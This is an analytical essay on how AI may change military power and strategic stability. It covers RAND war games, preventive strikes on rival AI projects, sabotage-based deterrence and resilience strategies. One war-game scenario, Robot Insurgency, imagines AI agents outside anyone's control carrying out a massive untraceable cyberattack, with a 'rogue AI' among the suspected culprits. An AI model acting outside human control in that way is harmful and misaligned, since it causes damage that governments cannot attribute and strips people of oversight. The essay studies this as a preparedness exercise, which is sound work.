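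Software can already reach a whole armed force quickly. By May 2026 the Pentagon was rolling out its AI platform, GenAI.mil, to a workforce of three million. That month the Marine Corps ordered every marine to complete a basic AI course by the end of the year. The course lasts 45 minutes, so it probably teaches little beyond what a chatbot can do.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks.

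The Minab strike supports their argument. Existing technology could have connected the 2019 record to the main database or compared every target with a recent satellite image, but someone in authority had to decide that it was worth doing. Better programmers would not have helped without that decision. Lewis told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them".

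AI speeds up only part of a project, so the remaining work limits how much time it can save, as Amdahl's law describes. The illustrative figures below assume that AI does the programming, planning and training ten times as fast and that everything else takes as long as before.

| Project | Programming, planning and training | Factories, approval and reorganisation | Total now | Total with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
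| A large drone force | 3 years | 7 years | 10 years | 7.3 years |
| A new tool for a cyber unit | 20 months | 4 months | 24 months | 6 months |

The drone force arrives about a quarter sooner, and the cyber tool arrives four times as fast. A cyber unit needs little hardware, and its staff already work with software. The same is true, to a lesser extent, of units that translate intercepted messages or search satellite images. If AI produces a sudden military advantage, it will probably come from work like this, where a small group can start using a better model within days.

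Kapoor and colleagues' argument fits tasks that many people must do together or that have no clear test of success. An army that wants to combine drones, infantry and artillery has to practise, and different branches must agree on who gives the orders. Choosing which targets would end a war is even harder. Maven could help increase the number of strikes in Iran, but Feldstein points out that such systems don't address whether more strikes lead to victory.

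Some military uses of AI are easy to test but still depend on physical work. AI can quickly improve a drone's guidance, and engineers can measure whether it hits the target more often, but someone still has to build the drones and get them to the front. Predictions of when an aircraft part will fail are also easy to check, but the repair depends on mechanics and spare parts.

Fear can also shorten the organisational delay, as it did in Ukraine, and so can a leader willing to drop safeguards. A government that let AI choose and attack targets without human review would save the 500 hours of checking in the earlier example, but it would discover bad data only after it had attacked.

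## What war games and expert studies say about fear of a wonder weapon

Fear of a rival's wonder weapon could start a war even if the weapon would never have worked. History is a poor guide to this danger because the most successful deterrent threats leave no evidence, as Booth and Reddie point out in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (2026). If a government considers an attack and decides against it, outsiders may never learn how close it came. Researchers therefore use war games, in which they give experienced people an invented crisis and record their arguments.

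### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

By October 2025 RAND had run nine AGI scenarios 52 times in total, according to Rich Girven, who works on the exercises. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now reports hundreds of runs. The scenarios range from economic disruption to Cyber Surprise, in which China gains an advantage in AI for cyber operations.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which ten to sixteen people meet for two hours, with no preparation. They usually play the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs them on the crisis, they discuss options that their imaginary staffs have drawn up, and they agree on advice for the president. Then the facilitator tells them what happened next, and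 they repeat the process. Players speak for the interests of the post they hold in the game, but don't have to imitate the person who really holds it.

RAND ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times. In it, China announces a $200 billion project to reach AGI within twelve months, and an American company then says it has already reached AGI and asks the government for immediate support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured more aggressive responses. All the players were responding to the same invented events, so their disagreement came from what they already believed about AGI. But the belief may not have caused the aggression, since people who favour tough policies may also be quicker to believe a rival's lead would be dangerous.

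A similar split appeared in an exercise about biology. In Viral Uplift, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants. Players' advice depended partly on whether they thought AI was a "force multiplier" for biological threats or a "game changer". This is close to the disagreement over whether AI will strengthen existing forces or produce a wonder weapon. Players also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them.

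Robot Insurgency begins with a huge cyberattack that the US government can't trace. A week later in the game, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible. In four runs, players favoured "very different and mutually incompatible responses" depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. A splendid first cyber strike might look much the same to its victim in the first few hours, and a government that guessed wrong could retaliate against an innocent country.

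Many players thought that the United States could not cope with such an attack today. They wanted secure communications, backup systems for critical infrastructure, a plan written in advance, and a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly. Private companies have much of the expertise for that. European officials had the same difficulty in three exercises about an AI-enabled cyber crisis, held with senior participants from Germany, the Netherlands and France. Governments had to rely on what the AI's developer chose to tell them (Shamir, van Soest et al., *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026).

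### What a game can and cannot test

Girven says the goal of RAND's exercises is "not prediction but preparedness". The exercises are good evidence of which questions officials would ask in a crisis and which beliefs would divide them, but weaker evidence of what a real government would do, because the participants spend only two hours in light role-play and face none of the consequences. All of them represent the United States, so the exercises show little about how Chinese leaders would react to the same news.

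A war game can't show whether a wonder weapon would work, because the game's designers decide that in advance. In July 2026 the think tank CSIS ran a war game for US lawmakers in which China attacked American networks. According to Defense One (2026), the attackers used AI to help steal credentials and interfere with logistics and routing systems. Players had to choose which networks to defend first and judge whether moving US forces would deter China or make things worse. CSIS wrote a scenario about disruption, but it could have written one in which every American missile failed to launch, and that would not have made a disarming strike any more likely.

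When officials take a scenario seriously, people can easily mistake their concern for evidence that it will happen. Axios reported in October 2026 that AI companies were rehearsing for "the day after" a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water, which they expected within 6 to 12 months. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, argues that American debates about cybersecurity have followed the same pattern for thirty years. Someone imagines a disaster, important people worry about it, and journalists treat the worry as evidence that the disaster is coming. Lawson's criticism applies more to how people use such exercises than to RAND's reports, which state that AGI is still hypothetical. Thirty years of false alarms also don't prove that the next one will be false, since no attacker in those years had anything like the AI models of 2026, but the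 case for taking those models seriously has to come from tests and real attacks.

### Attacking a weapon that would never have worked

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game in which teams play as governments and technology companies. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI. The game's developers say they have grown more concerned about this over time.

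Karl Mueller examines why a real government might do the same in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He distinguishes strategic reality (what a technology can do) from strategic perception (what leaders believe it can do). Even if Fearon is right about disarming strikes, a frightened government may not believe it. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq largely because of weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist.

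A calculation with invented numbers shows how fear of a weapon that may not work can lead to an attack. Suppose a government thinks that a rival's wonder weapon would do it 100 units of harm. Attacking the rival's AI project would do the government 20 units of harm and have a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project. If the weapon were certain to work, the attack would prevent 50 units of harm on average. The attack therefore looks worthwhile to any government that puts the weapon's chance of working above 40 per cent, even if the true chance is zero.

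Mueller calls such an attack preventive and describes three ways to avert one. One is to protect a state's AI projects by defending them, hiding them, or spreading them over many sites with spare capacity. If this cut the attacker's chance of success to 10 per cent, the attack would prevent at most 10 units of harm and still cost 20. Mueller points out that this reasoning fails if attacking costs little. A hacking operation that cost 1 unit would be worth trying even with a 10 per cent chance of success, as long as the attacker thought the weapon had more than a 10 per cent chance of working. The defender also has to pay for most of its protection in advance, and the attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. Mueller's approach also includes striking the rival's forces before they can attack, which could itself start a major war.

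A state can also deter an attack by threatening retaliation. In this example, an attacker that expected to lose 60 units would have no reason to attack. The United States and China already have powerful armed forces, so this may cost them less than protecting every data centre. But few people would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a damaged power supply, and an attacker that expects to remain anonymous has little reason to fear retaliation. Damaging the attacker's own AI projects in return may not be enough either. Mueller notes that a state losing the race might accept such an exchange, as a chess player would give up a rook to take a queen.

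The remaining way to discourage an attack is to make peace more attractive. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 because its leaders thought waiting would be worse, and Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders feeling the same if they were about to lose the race to AGI decisively. The leading state could share technology, develop some of it jointly, or be more open about its plans. If the rival then expected to lose only 30 units by falling behind, an attack would prevent at most 15 units of that loss, which wouldn't be enough to justify it. But the leading state could break its promises later, and its rival will give more weight to its actions than to its words.

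These methods can conflict. A state can't protect its data centres as fully as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure its rival, and technology that it shares could help the rival attack. Mueller sees most promise in measures that threaten nobody, such as spare capacity and better ways of finding out who carried out an attack. He also advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its military. That is difficult because AI companies influence the public's expectations more than the US government does, and they have good reason to raise those expectations to attract investors.

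China might not want to attack at all. Mueller suggests that it could let the Americans reach AGI first, learn what it can by spying, and then put the technology to better use. A government that expects AGI to bring a systemic shift rather than a wonder weapon has much less to fear from coming second. So the risk of war could depend partly on which of the two outcomes leaders believe is more likely.

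### Whether faster progress would be safer

Two other contributors to the collection disagree about whether the race is the danger. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, is more worried about a long period in which everyone knows that transformative AI is coming but nobody can tell how close anyone else is. When a state can't tell whether a rival's new capability is meant for defence or attack, it tends to assume the worst and arm itself, which makes the rival do the same, a pattern political scientists call the security dilemma. Kreps points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union poorly understood each other's intentions and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI is harder to observe than nuclear weapons because much of the progress is in code and data, and there are no missiles to count.

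She therefore argues that reaching AGI quickly might be safer, if governments can follow each other's progress through published tests and the size of computing projects. AGI might then help to prevent wars by forecasting how a rival would react to a move such as a blockade. Mueller, like Fearon, doubts that it could forecast such reactions well, partly because there are few historical cases to learn from.

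Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, thinks speed makes the race dangerous because companies that fear losing their lead spend less time on safety. He wrote in 2025 that outside testers had days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did.

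Brundage expects armed forces to face the same pressure. One result could be a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other and do great damage before anyone can stop them. He also fears that a state might attack because it thinks a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. The Cold War powers had years to develop hotlines and a shared understanding of deterrence, but AI could change the situation within weeks. He wants common safety standards, inspections that rely partly on tracking advanced chips, and penalties for states that refuse.

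Their disagreement depends partly on how much more dangerous each year becomes as progress speeds up. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose the long period of uncertainty that worries Kreps lasts 20 years and carries a 2 per cent risk of war each year, for a total risk of about 33 per cent. If faster progress shortened the period to four years and the yearly risk stayed the same, the total would fall to about 8 per cent. But if the mistakes that Brundage expects raised the yearly risk to 10 per cent, the total would be about 34 per cent, no lower than with slower progress.

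The events of 2026 complicate Kreps's argument. She expected AGI to take 15 to 30 years, but progress has been much faster, which by her reasoning should shorten the dangerous period. However, she wanted openness as well as speed, and openness has so far lagged. For example, much of METR's evidence about Anthropic's research is still secret, and a foreign government would have even more reason than the public to wonder what the company had left out.

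### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that states will fear each other's AI projects, and want to use that fear to keep the peace. Under their proposal, "mutually assured AI malfunction", any state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, by anything from a covert cyberattack to a missile strike on a data centre. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes the idea as an analogue of nuclear mutually assured destruction. The proposal is part of a wider strategy that also aims to stop advanced chips from spreading uncontrollably and to keep the United States competitive.

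The proposal assumes that leaders believe superintelligence has a good chance of giving its first owner a decisive advantage, and believe it strongly enough to risk a war. If they agreed with Fearon that nuclear deterrence would survive, a threat to bomb data centres would be hard to take seriously. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists the strength of nuclear deterrence among the reasons for doubt.

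Rivals also need time to act. IAPS thinks that if superintelligence took months or years to develop, China would probably notice and could respond. A sudden leap might catch China unprepared, but IAPS would find such a leap surprising because progress has been fairly steady. That is less reassuring after April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview's results on AISI's long cyber tasks were far above the institute's own trend.

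Critics object mainly that the policy could cause the war it is meant to prevent. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay in RAND's AGI newsletter, argues for restraint and mutual assurance instead of threats of preventive war. To carry out such a threat, a government would have to decide from outside which of a rival's projects had gone too far. The uncertainty that worries Kreps would be most dangerous then, because a wrong guess could lead to an attack on an ordinary commercial data centre.

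RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* uses game theory to examine the same rivalry. It starts from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. For example, the United States and China might each gain 3 points if neither sabotaged the other and only 1 if both did, while a state that sabotaged alone would gain 4 and its victim nothing. Each would then choose sabotage, and both would get 1 point instead of 3. In RAND's model, too, both states adopt a policy of sabotage, even though cooperation brings the most economic growth. Adding wonder weapons and the option of striking first made the rivalry in the model less stable.

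The model partly supports Hendrycks and colleagues, because the states in it have a strong reason to interfere with each other's projects. But their proposal works best if nobody has to carry out the threat of sabotage, and in the model both states choose sabotage. Like the results of the drone battle equations, this result follows from the modeller's assumptions, in this case about what each side gains and loses. It doesn't show whether real leaders see the race that way.

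### Riding out the arrival of AGI

Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" applies an idea from nuclear strategy to AI. A state with a second-strike capability can ride out a nuclear attack, so it doesn't have to fire its missiles at the first warning. Under their proposal, the United States wouldn't threaten anyone's AI projects. It would make its own AI industry more resilient, so that a rival had less to gain by attacking it, and would develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as they appeared. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down, and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards.

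A government could adopt this policy whether it put the chance of a wonder weapon at 1 per cent or 30 per cent, though the higher figure would justify spending more. The policy does assume that no weapon will arrive so suddenly, or work so completely, that the United States has no chance to respond.

The main objection to protective measures is that they are often expensive. Mueller acknowledges this in his own chapter, along with the risks that they can slow a country's AI progress and that a partial defence may be worth little if the attacker can go around it. Most American AI projects belong to private companies, which may refuse to pay for backup sites that they don't think they need. If being first does bring an overwhelming advantage, money and time spent on resilience could help a rival to win.

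In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) models how different levels of AI-related losses would affect a country's gains from the technology, and finds that even a modest advantage in resilience could grow into a decisive competitive advantage over time. A country that loses less to each failure has more left to invest. But resilience helps this way only if the competition lasts for years, and people who believe in wonder weapons expect it to end much sooner.

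A government can't easily follow both policies at once. Sabotage deters a state only if its AI projects are vulnerable, and Rideout would make American ones harder to damage. Mueller notes that even making them vulnerable on purpose would be difficult, because they are spread among several companies and many of their parts have substitutes.

The policies also carry different risks. If no wonder weapon is possible, a country that chose Rideout will have paid for backups that still protect it against ordinary cyberattacks, while one that relied on sabotage may have attacked a nuclear power needlessly. If a wonder weapon is possible and arrives quickly, Rideout would not delay it, and the countermeasures might not be ready in time.
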